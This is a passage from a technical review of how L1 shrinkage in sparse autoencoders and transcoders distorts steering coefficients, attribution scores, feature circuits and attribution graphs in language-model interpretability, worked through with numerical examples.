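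Steering with a latent that fires on a concept does not always make the model write about that concept. Chalnev and colleagues describe a latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary that fires on the names of months, but steering with its direction makes the model produce the digits of years. The latent fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Steering with another latent, which fires on "say", increases the activation of a latent for "hello".

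For some latents, no coefficient is large enough. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with the decoder direction of their London latent, the model didn't mention London even at high scales. The best score, the product of task success and coherence, was 0.007 out of 1. They then fitted a linear map from steering directions to their effects on the dictionary's latents, and used it to pick a direction that should raise the London latent in the generated text. That direction scored 0.575, so the model could evidently be steered towards London from the same layer, but not with that latent's decoder direction.

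The choice of latents explains much of the disagreement over whether SAE steering works. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. An AI judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the final score was their harmonic mean. SAEs scored well below prompting and fine-tuning, and below steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, so L1 shrinkage can't explain their low scores.

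Jørgensen and Hansen used the same benchmark but chose latents by matching them to the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the clamp separately for each latent. Their scores came close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but were still below those of prompting. The paper's subtitle, which says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, therefore overstates the results. The chosen latents still steered better than randomly picked ones when both had the same kind of published labels, so the improvement did not come only from clearer labels.

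Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in all five of their architectures. Without any selection, average scores on the three models were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Selecting latents by the "output score", a measure of how much a latent changes the model's output that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed in 2025, raised the averages to between 0.23 and 0.29. Their own measure, based on how much a latent sharpens or flattens the model's next-token predictions, raised them further, to between 0.29 and 0.40. Some of that gain may come from trying several subsets of latents and keeping the best one for each dictionary. In their abstract, they claim an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the model averages they report show gains of 13 to 41%.

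*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that adding a small L2 penalty on the weights of TopK dictionaries roughly doubled how often steering succeeded on Pythia-70M. TopK dictionaries are trained without an L1 penalty on their activations, so such a penalty can't explain why the dictionaries without weight regularization steered poorly.

### Correlated latents

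Templeton and colleagues suggested instead that the large clamps may be needed because steering changes only one feature, which then has to make up for the several related features that normally appear with it.

Khan and colleagues' results fit this idea fairly well. If two decoder directions have cosine similarity c, adding α units of one also adds αc along the other. Steering a crowded latent, one with many close neighbours, would therefore also add to related features, so it should need a smaller coefficient. The rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was negative, at −0.29 in the smaller Gemma model and −0.55 in the larger one at the same layer. The correlation was weaker on Llama, and in a Qwen model crowding predicted only whether a latent could steer at all.

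The Eiffel Tower experiment counts against it, though not decisively. Steering two or eight tower latents together, spread over several layers, was only marginally better than steering one. Those latents may have been near-duplicates, in which case the related features that normally accompany the tower would not have changed. The search over eight coefficients was also noisy and may have missed the best combination.

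### Small pushes and later layers

Steering with the Eiffel Tower latent had almost no effect on the model's answers until the coefficient approached half the typical activation length, and then the answers changed abruptly.

Some of this flatness comes from looking at text instead of probabilities. Suppose each unit of steering adds 0.5 to the logit of "tower", which starts 8 below that of the most likely word. If the model always writes its most likely word, the text doesn't change until the coefficient reaches 16, even though every unit has the same effect on the logit. The network may also be insensitive to small pushes. It stores many overlapping features, so each one picks up a little interference from the others, and a model that reacted to every small amount of "tower" would mention towers constantly. In an L1 dictionary, a threshold like this makes the units matter more, because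 steering that is slightly too weak can have no visible effect.

Normalization in later layers makes the length of the whole activation vector relevant. Before a layer uses the residual stream, it rescales the vector to a standard length. If the vector has length R and the experimenter adds α units in a direction at right angles to it, the share of the rescaled vector along the new direction is

α/√(R² + α²),

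and everything else shrinks to R/√(R² + α²) of its former size. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, R is about 15. For the Eiffel Tower latent, this gives:

| Multiple of the latent's maximum | Coefficient | Share along the tower direction | What remains of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.30 | 95% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 84% |
| 5 | 24 | 0.85 | 53% |
| 10 | 48 | 0.95 | 30% |
| 100 | 477 | 1.00 | 3% |

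Raising the coefficient from 5 to 10 times the maximum activation hardly increases the tower direction's component in the next layer's input, but it removes almost half of what remained of everything else. This is consistent with the model producing gibberish at high coefficients. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the same limit for every SAE method it tested, including TopK, because strong clamping pushes the model outside its normal operating range.

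The vectors also get longer with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, their length is roughly equal to the layer number, so a steering vector of length 7.5 added at layer 15 is half the typical length there but only a quarter of the typical length at layer 30, unless the layers in between amplify it. The initial addition therefore has to be larger to have much effect near the output.

If what matters is α relative to R, the latent's maximum is an arbitrary unit, and we should expect different multiples. A latent whose maximum is a tenth of the typical length would need five times its maximum to reach half that length, and one that peaks at a twentieth would need ten times. This might be why Claude still worked at multiples that broke Llama. Anthropic has not published the lengths needed to check this.

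### Copying a multiplier to another dictionary

Shrinkage explains little of why coefficients are large, but it can still spoil an experiment that reuses a multiplier from elsewhere, because the usable range is narrow. When asked "Who are you?", the steered Llama model claimed to be a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 brought in the Eiffel Tower. A 25% shortfall from shrinkage changes the steering strength by a factor of 1.33, nearly as much as the factor of 1.375 between these two coefficients.

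A coefficient of twice the recorded maximum might work in a TopK dictionary and do nothing in an L1 dictionary trained on the same layer, where it amounts to only one and a half times the true maximum. Comparing the two dictionaries at that multiplier would then underrate the L1 latents, even if their directions were equally good. Tuning the coefficient separately for each dictionary removes this bias. So does setting it as a fraction of the typical activation length, or by the rise in the model's loss, as Chalnev and colleagues did.

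## Attribution scores built from activation times gradient

Researchers first have to find which latents are worth ablating or steering. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents at every layer, and ablating them one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Each estimate is proportional to the latent's reported activation, which an L1 dictionary usually underestimates, so the score is usually too small, by more for some latents than for others.

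### The formula

Let m be the output of interest, such as the difference between the model's scores for two possible next words. If the experimenter keeps the error term and changes latent i's activation from f_i to f_i′, the model's activation x moves by (f_i′ − f_i)v_i. For a small change, the output moves by that distance times the slope of m in the direction v_i:

change in m ≈ (f_i′ − f_i)(v_i · ∇m).

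∇m is the gradient of m with respect to x. Zeroing a feature sets f_i′ to 0, so the predicted drop in the output is f_i(v_i · ∇m). In the example with features A to D, v_i · ∇m is the output weight.

If the gradient comes from the original model's run, shrinkage doesn't change it. The score is then f times the gradient instead of g times, so it is too small by the factor f/g. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gets this gradient by adding the reconstruction x̂ to x and subtracting a copy of x̂ that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two cancel numerically, so the model runs as usual, but the gradient still reaches the latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) achieves the same effect by treating the error term e = x − x̂ as a constant. Otherwise, e would cancel any change a latent made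 to x̂, and every latent would score zero.

If the later layers run on the reconstruction instead, both factors change, and shrinkage can also make scores too high. Suppose m is the log-probability of the right word, which has only one competitor and leads it by 3 logits in the original model but by 2 with the reconstruction. The slope of m with respect to that lead is one minus the word's probability, which is 0.047 in the original model and 0.119 with the reconstruction. A latent whose activation is two thirds of its feature's true strength, as B's is, then scores about 1.7 times what it would with the true strength and the original slope.

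Normalization has an effect in the same direction, because dividing by the length of a shorter vector makes the gradient larger. If the whole activation vector shrank by a single factor just before a normalization step, the larger gradient would exactly cancel the smaller activation.

### How A overtakes B

The table below gives the four latents' scores, calculated with the gradient from the original model. The last two columns show each feature's share of the total, first from the true contributions and then from the latents' scores.

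| Node | True contribution | Score | Share of true total | Share of latent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 34% | 50% |
| B | 12 | 8 | 41% | 44% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 10% | 6% |
| D | 4 | 0 | 14% | 0% |
| Error node | | 11 | | |

Every active latent loses δ times its weight, which is 1 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. B contributes more than A but has four times the weight, so it loses four times as much and falls behind. In general, if latent 2 truly contributes more than latent 1, their scores come out in the wrong order when

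g₂w₂ − g₁w₁ < δ(w₂ − w₁).

B's true lead is 2 and the right-hand side is 3, so the order flips. If δ were two thirds, the two latents would tie. The scores are skewed toward large activations in the sense that a flip always puts the latent with the smaller weight ahead, and that latent must be more strongly active for its contribution to come close to the other's.

Researchers usually keep only the latents that score above some cut-off. A cut-off of 2 would keep all four features if applied to their true contributions, but it keeps only A and B when applied to the scores. Lowering it to 0.5 also keeps C, but no positive cut-off keeps D, because its score is zero. The error node scores 11, or 38% of the 29 units, which makes it the largest node in the graph.

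Shrinkage can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* counts the latents needed to reach 50%, 80% and 90% of the total absolute attribution. In the example, three features are needed to reach 80% of the true total, but only two latents are needed to reach 80% of the latents' total.

### When the order survives

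If all the weights are equal, all the active latents lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Their relative sizes do change, and features weaker than δ still disappear.

The order also stays the same if every activation in the dictionary shrinks by the same fraction, since all scores then shrink by the same factor. An encoder that rescales instead of subtracting doesn't guarantee this, because each latent has its own factor. If A always appeared at strength 10 and B always at 3, rescaling would still give 9 and 2, and A would still rank above B.

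When a latent fires on both prompts, comparing them cancels the shortfall, as in patching. Marks and colleagues use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers" to study whether the model continues with "is" or "are". A latent for plural subjects should fire only on the second prompt, so the shortfall doesn't cancel and the latent's score is too low by the full δ times its weight. The comparison therefore helps least with latents that detect the property that differs between the prompts, which are usually the ones the researcher is looking for.

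### Why a better gradient doesn't help

Attribution patching has a better-known weakness, which is that the slope at one point may be a poor guide to a large change. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* explains, a component scores near zero wherever the gradient is near zero, however much it matters. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the slope at several points between the two values:

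change in m ≈ (f_i′ − f_i) × average of (v_i · ∇m) along the path.

Marks and colleagues averaged over ten points. On their latents, the one-point estimate was generally good, but it was too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where averaging improved it.

Averaging doesn't correct for shrinkage, because even a perfect estimate only recovers the exact ablation effect. That effect is itself too small, since zeroing the latent removes only an amount f of the feature.

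The same goes for the newer corrections listed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). They change how gradients pass through attention and normalization, average along a path, or add a second-order term, but none of them changes f. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that attribution patching can agree almost perfectly with exact patching, with correlations of at least 0.9996 on latents of GPT-2 small. This is good evidence that the gradients are accurate, but it can't reveal shrinkage because exact patching uses the same reported activations.

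Switching to a TopK dictionary removes the L1 penalty but makes a different attribution error worse. Some graphs estimate how zeroing one latent changes the already active latents at the next layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on small Pythia models. In five pairs of TopK dictionaries, zeroing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that became active or inactive accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in activation, compared with 5% in a pair of ReLU dictionaries.

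The difference arises at the threshold, where a ReLU latent turns on gradually from zero but a TopK latent jumps straight to the level of the weakest active latent. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted values reduced the median error on one pair from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. But these more accurate latent activations predicted the model's output on verb agreement less well, so the effect on the model still has to be measured directly.

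### Circuits of latents and error nodes

*Sparse Feature Circuits* used attribution scores to find circuits, the parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. Marks and colleagues attached dictionaries to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. They treated each latent at each token position as a node, along with each error term. For a behaviour such as choosing between "is" and "are", they estimated every node's effect with integrated gradients, averaged the effects over many examples and kept the nodes whose absolute effect exceeded a threshold. They scored the edges between nodes with a similar calculation.

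They tested each circuit by replacing everything outside it with its average value. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the average output with only the circuit intact, m(M) is that of the whole model and m(∅) is that with every node replaced. Completeness is the same calculation for everything except the circuit, so a good circuit scores near 1 on faithfulness and near 0 on completeness. Because the examples used to find the circuits contained different words from the test examples, they left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation.

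The conference version, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), studies Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues trained their own L1 dictionaries for Pythia-70M but used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, so the skew derived above is predicted only for the Pythia circuits.

The appendix gives λ = 0.1 for Pythia, but the printed loss uses the length of the error and not its square, which changes the derivation. Lengthening one latent's activation a little shortens the error at the rate (e · v_i)/‖e‖ and costs λ, so at the optimum

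e · v_i = λ‖e‖.

For orthogonal features, each active latent therefore falls short by a tenth of the length of that token's error. The shortfall would be zero for a feature that was alone and perfectly learned, and large on tokens that the dictionary reconstructs badly. At any one token, all active latents fall short by the same amount, so A can still overtake B.

The size of the effect depends on the error's length. In the layer-4 residual dictionary, an average of 61 latents were active and their activations added up to 23, or about 0.38 each. An error one unit long would make each activation 0.1 too low, which is about a fifth of a typical latent's true strength. This estimate is rough because real features overlap and a trained encoder doesn't reach the optimum exactly.

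About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour on the agreement task in Pythia, and about 500 did so in Gemma. The circuits labelled by hand used a higher threshold to keep the work manageable. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girl that the teacher sees has", this left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21 in Pythia. Latents like C are most likely to be missed when the threshold is high. Recomputing the scores with corrected activations would show whether any were.

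### What the error nodes carry

Keeping the error nodes guarantees that the first-order scores add up. Since x − b_dec is the sum of every f_i v_i plus the error, multiplying both sides by the gradient gives

f₁(v₁ · ∇m) + f₂(v₂ · ∇m) + … + e · ∇m = (x − b_dec) · ∇m.

The right-hand side contains no latent activations, so the equation would hold even if the dictionary assigned zero to every latent and left all 29 units in the error node. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the dictionary has divided it correctly among the latents.

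The faithfulness score has a similar problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that removed nodes are set to zero. A circuit of A, B and the error node then produces 28 of the 29 units, or 97%. Removing the error node lowers that to 59%, while A and B at their true strengths would produce 76%. The 97% figure includes everything in the error node, including C's missing strength and all of D, while the 59% figure omits part of A and B. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that a circuit with error nodes relies on an uninterpreted remainder, whose role in the behaviour can't be inferred from reconstruction accuracy.

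In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues reported errors of 1 to 15% of the variance for their Pythia dictionaries. Li's two ReLU dictionaries, which appear to come from the same release, left 17% and 22% of the variance unexplained. The difference may come from the text, since Marks and colleagues trained on the first 128 tokens of documents and Li sampled from sequences of 2,048 tokens.

These modest shares of variance strongly affected the model's behaviour. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Marks and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in a plot.

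Shrinkage could produce this pattern. When every layer's residual stream passes through a dictionary and the errors aren't added back, each dictionary receives a feature that the previous one has already weakened. With a shortfall of 1 per layer, B would be gone after three layers. An attention or MLP output passes through its dictionary only once before joining the stream. But the disruption also occurred in Gemma, whose dictionaries have no L1 penalty, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. Any other error in the residual stream would also build up across layers.

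Two other results suggest that shrinkage did limited damage in the Pythia experiments. The first concerns completeness: removing a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the agreement task, even with all the error nodes left in place. In the linear example, by contrast, removing A and B while keeping the error node leaves 12 of 29 units, or 41%. Either little of the relevant features remained in Pythia's error terms, or what remained was too weak to affect the later layers.

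The second is an experiment on a classifier that was meant to tell professors from nurses. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. Marks and colleagues used the single-prompt score, where no contrast can cancel the shortfall, to find a circuit of 67 latents. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to the profession and zeroed them. On balanced data, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% is chance. They then retrained it on the same skewed training set, so it could have used any gender signal that zeroing had left behind. After retraining, agreement with gender was 52.0% and accuracy on profession was 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. For this purpose, the scores evidently identified enough of the right latents, and whatever δ remained was of little use to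 the classifier.

### Dividing the error into parts

It would be useful to know how much of an error node the same dictionary could recover with more accurate activations. In the example, correcting the active latents would recover 7 of the 11 units, and recovering the other 4 would require D's latent to become active.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) divided the error in a related way for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the best linear map from the activation x to the error vector, then called the part this map predicted "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". About half of the error vector was linear, ranging from 15 to 72% across dictionaries. Putting either part back into the model reduced the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size, so neither is just noise.

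If every activation were underestimated by the same few per cent, the error would be a small multiple of x, and therefore entirely linear in x. Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, so Engels and colleagues checked for this. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, so it contained much more than uniform shrinkage. The 10% shortfall may itself come from imperfect directions rather than shrinkage.

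This division would not isolate the shortfall in an L1 dictionary. The shortfall is zero when a feature is absent and δ when its latent fires. A linear map can only approximate this step, so some of the shortfall would end up in the nonlinear part.

Their second experiment comes closer to measuring the recoverable share. They kept the decoder directions of the Gemma Scope dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a search that chose latents and activations for each token, using the same number of latents as the encoder. Unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. Because the search could also pick different latents, correcting the activations alone would probably recover less. The gain would probably be larger for an L1 dictionary.

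A different dictionary may recover more of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) divided the error in the same way for dictionaries trained only on clinical text. Their errors were smaller and less linear than Gemma Scope's, which suggests that some of Gemma Scope's linear error comes from features that a more specialised dictionary would learn. For similar reasons, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends separate tests of the training data, the encoder's accuracy and the training objective, which is the source of L1 shrinkage.

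These divisions all apply to the error vector, but an error node's score also depends on the gradient. In the example, D supplies 18% of the error's squared length (0.64 of 3.64 units) but 36% of the attribution (4 of 11 units). Finding the recoverable part of an error node would therefore require multiplying each part of the error by the gradient for the behaviour being studied.

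## Circuits drawn from transcoder replacement models

An MLP layer, the part of a language model that processes each token separately, usually sits between the latents of one layer and those of the next. It is nonlinear, so a gradient taken through it describes only small changes around one input. Researchers can avoid this problem with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. They can then calculate the connection between two latents from the dictionary's weights.

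Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and traced circuits through them. They used an L1 penalty:

‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. The same loss appears in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of biological cells. The one-feature calculation still holds if the true strength g now means the amount of the feature's direction in the MLP layer's output. With decoder vectors of length one, an L1 transcoder reports λ/2 less than that.

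*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. It has a single activation and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so if the activation is 10% too low, its contribution to each of those layers is also 10% too low. *Circuit Tracing* trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a different penalty from Dunefsky's.

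### Running the whole model on transcoders

The full replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoders' prediction. Attention works as usual. Each transcoder reads a residual stream that earlier transcoders have altered, so a shortfall at one layer can reduce the input to the next.

In a chain where each latent is driven only by the one before it, underestimation accumulates quickly. If each step keeps 87% of the correct strength, about 50% (0.87⁵) remains after five steps. If each step instead subtracts 1, a feature of strength 10 also ends at 5, but weak features drop to zero along the way.

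The shortfall is smaller than that in language models, because each MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves what was there in place. Suppose each of five layers increases a feature by half its current amount. The feature grows by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6. If transcoders supply only 87% of each addition, it grows by a factor of 1.435⁵, or 6.1, which is 80% of the correct value.

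Normalization helps less evenly, because it can fully undo a loss only if every feature loses the same fraction. After an L1 shortfall of 1, features A and B from the earlier example have strengths of 9 and 2 instead of 10 and 3. If these and the weaker C and D make up the whole stream, normalization scales it up 1.15 times as much as it would the original. This gives A a strength of 10.3, which is slightly too high, but B only 2.3. A later latent that depends on a strong B may then fail to fire.

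The full replacement model of the largest 18-layer CLT predicted the same next token as the original model in about 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a GPT-2 small CLT.

These figures can't show how much of the disagreement comes from shrinkage. The 18-layer CLT had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest CLT for Haiku had 21.7%. If these are shares of the squared length, the predictions would be about 6% and 12% shorter than their targets even without shrinkage. The transcoders also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, which adds further errors.

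### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

Because of these errors, Ameisen and colleagues draw their circuits from a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalization denominators at their values from the original run. They then add the transcoders' reconstruction error at every layer and token as a constant, so the local model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

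The shortfall no longer compounds through the activations, since every latent reads the same residual stream as in the original model. It does remain in the edges of the attribution graph, the diagram of which latents influence which others on that prompt. The edge from a source latent s to a target t has the weight

f_s · w_{s→t}.

Here f_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the virtual weight, the amount the target's input rises per unit of the source's activation. This weight sums the contributions of every linear path from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's input before its threshold is the sum of all its incoming edges, including those from error nodes and tokens.

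If the source latent's activation is too low by δ, its edge is too small by δ times the virtual weight, and an error node carries the difference, as in the attribution scores for SAE latents. Shrinkage does not change the virtual weight. Dunefsky and colleagues had already split their circuits into input-dependent and input-independent parts, and shrinkage affects the input-dependent part through the activation.

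One could therefore avoid the problem by studying virtual weights alone. Unfortunately, many large ones connect latents that never fire together, so they have no effect on real text. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by multiplying each virtual weight by

E[f_s f_t] / E[f_t],

which averages the source's activation, giving more weight to tokens where the target fires strongly. This brings shrinkage back. If all the target's activations are too low by the same fraction, the error cancels, but the source's error remains.

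The activations are exact for the prompt, but the unexplained share of influence still grows with each step when someone traces a graph backwards. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path that reaches one ends there. Suppose that, as in the L1 example, 18 of the 29 units entering each latent come from other latents and 11 from error nodes. The graph then explains 62% of the influence one step back, 39% two steps back and 9% five steps back.

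Two scores for the graphs show something similar. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from somewhere other than error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the output's influence can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", a CLT and a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders had these scores:

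| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The per-layer and CLT graphs lose almost the same share of influence per step. If the per-layer graph loses 22% at each of four steps, it keeps 0.78⁴, or 0.37. If the CLT graph loses 20% at each of a little over two steps, it keeps about 0.61. This is only a rough reading of the scores, but it fits the path lengths for another prompt, an analogy about capital cities. Those paths averaged 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. Most of the CLT's advantage here seems to come from having fewer steps.

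### What a tanh penalty changes

Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs have less shrinkage than an L1 transcoder would, at least for strong features, because their penalty levels off. For each latent it is

λ tanh(cy),

where y is the latent's activation times the length of its decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Multiplying by this length serves the same purpose as fixing every decoder direction at length one.

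For a single feature of strength g, the loss is (g − y)² + λ tanh(cy). At the minimum its slope is zero, which gives

y = g − (λc/2) sech²(cy).

The function sech²(cy) falls quickly, from 1 when cy is 0 to 0.42 when cy is 1 and about 0.01 when cy is 3. So a barely active latent loses almost λc/2, as it would under an L1 penalty with the same starting slope, while a strong latent loses almost nothing.

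This example compares the two penalties with λ = 4 and c = 0.5, so λc/2 = 1. In the table, A to D are latents with edges into one target, and their virtual weights are the earlier output weights.

| Source | True strength | Reported, L1 | Reported, tanh | True edge | Edge, L1 | Edge, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10.0 | 10 | 9 | 10.0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 12 | 8 | 11.1 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
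| D | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Error node | | | | 0 | 11 | 6.7 |

B is correctly ahead of A again. C has barely improved, and D is still missing from the graph because the two penalties are equally steep at zero. D now accounts for most of the error node, 4 of its 6.7 units.

This is a calculation for one feature, with settings chosen to match the L1 example, not a measurement of trained CLTs. It also lets y take the best value for each token separately, which a real encoder can't do. CLTs use JumpReLU, so above its threshold a latent's activation is a linear function of the residual stream and can't match the curve from 0.6 to 10.

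More realistic settings come from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which recommends c = 4 and a λ of about 10 to 20 for SAEs and crosscoders, with activations scaled so that a typical entry is about 1. The tanh is then flat for any y much above 1, so each active latent adds a nearly constant penalty of λ. Keeping a feature adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds g² in reconstruction error. The loss is therefore lowest when every feature weaker than √λ is dropped and the others keep almost exactly their true strength. For λ = 20, the cut-off is about 4.5. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a feature at that cut-off would supply about 0.5% of the typical squared length.

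If the CLTs were trained with similar settings, their weak features are more likely to be missing than underestimated. This could be better or worse for a circuit than L1 shrinkage, depending on the cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 2 would leave A and B exact and put the 7 units from C and D in the error node. A cut-off of 4 would also remove B, leaving 19 of the 29 units unexplained.

Anthropic had tried the tanh penalty a year earlier as a remedy for shrinkage. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that tanh SAEs gave a better trade-off between sparsity and model performance, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many fired very often, the most frequent on over 10% of the data, and the researchers put the idea aside. Anthropic later found in experiments that such latents might be less of a problem than they had seemed, at least in large, very sparse dictionaries.

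### What pruning removes

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it before studying it. The pruning procedure takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. It then multiplies the scaled values along each path from a node to the output and sums the products to get that node's influence. By default, it keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then the most influential edges between them that account for about 98%.

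Suppose the target in the table is the output. With L1 activations, the error node has 38% of the influence, A has 31%, B has 28% and C has 3%. The published pseudocode keeps nodes in order of influence and stops before the running total exceeds 80%. It therefore keeps the error node and A but removes B, which actually contributes the most. With tanh activations, B and A come first and together make up 73%, so both survive, as they would if the true strengths were known.

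The exact stopping point matters much less in a real graph, where no single node is likely to hold 28% of the influence. But the pseudocode ranks error nodes together with latents, so error nodes use up part of the 80%. In the L1 example, they take up 38 percentage points, which leaves room for 42 of the latents' 62. The latents with the least influence are cut, and shrinkage pushes weak latents down the ranking.

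For one acronym prompt, pruning at a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Pruned latents count as error in this score, so an error node's share after pruning can include them as well as shrinkage and features with no latent.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by five research groups, compared two ways of getting a small graph, pruning and training a sparser transcoder. They recommend training with roughly five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. Their advice is for tanh and TopK dictionaries, but it should suit L1 transcoders too, because a lower λ reduces the shortfall and pruning afterwards doesn't change any activation.

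### Testing the graph on the original model

Because the local model matches the original by construction, researchers can only test it by intervening on it. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72.

That is good evidence that the graphs pick out roughly the right connections, but weak evidence about shrinkage, since the prediction and the ablation both use the reported activations. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that freezing the attention patterns nearly guarantees that the experiment will confirm direct connections. The informative test is whether a change passes correctly through one latent to the next.

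In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the results at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the local model's errors were much larger in the size of the response than in its direction. Local models with larger dictionaries had larger errors in size. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause, because the local model keeps dividing by the residual stream's original length even when the change makes the stream longer.

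Missing strength could add to these differences, because the local model treats error nodes as constants. If a change to the input should raise D from 0.8 to 0.9, D stays at 0.8 in the local model. An encoder that rescales activations weakens every change, and these losses multiply along a chain, as they do in the full replacement model. An encoder that subtracts a constant doesn't weaken changes as long as the latent stays active. No test so far has separated these effects from those of the frozen normalization.

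The graphs often describe the direction of an effect correctly even when the intervention needed to produce it is surprisingly large. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original activations, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They usually used a factor of −1, which reverses the sign. In the prompt "calc: 36+59=", reversing Haiku's latents for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. In the acronym prompt, reversing a latent that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect, and they needed a factor of −5. When they switched on inactive latents, they often used activations well above the usual range.

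Shrinkage may explain why a few weak latents need negative factors, but it is unlikely to explain why strong ones do. A factor of −1 exactly removes a feature when the latent's activation is half the feature's true strength, and a factor of −5 does so when it is a sixth. In the tanh calculation, removing B would take a factor of only −0.08, and removing C, which is near the threshold, would take about −1.6.

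The researchers' explanation is that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism. They change a latent's output over a limited range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, which blocks any further effects within it. Related latents can also continue to perform the same function. The group for the second letter contained only one latent, whose effect on the output was mostly indirect, while the group for the first letter contained six. The interventions also leave any part of the mechanism in the error nodes unchanged.

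Two of the method's stated limitations are harder to separate from shrinkage. First, a graph shows only active latents, although a model's answer may depend on a latent that something else has suppressed. A feature like D therefore looks the same as one that is absent. Second, error nodes sometimes hide almost everything. On a jailbreak prompt with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the unusual prompt, which seems a more likely cause than a penalty that applies equally to ordinary text.

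The graphs also don't show why the model attended to particular tokens, and more accurate activations would not change that. For example, when Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier in the text but not how the model found it.

### What the replications measured

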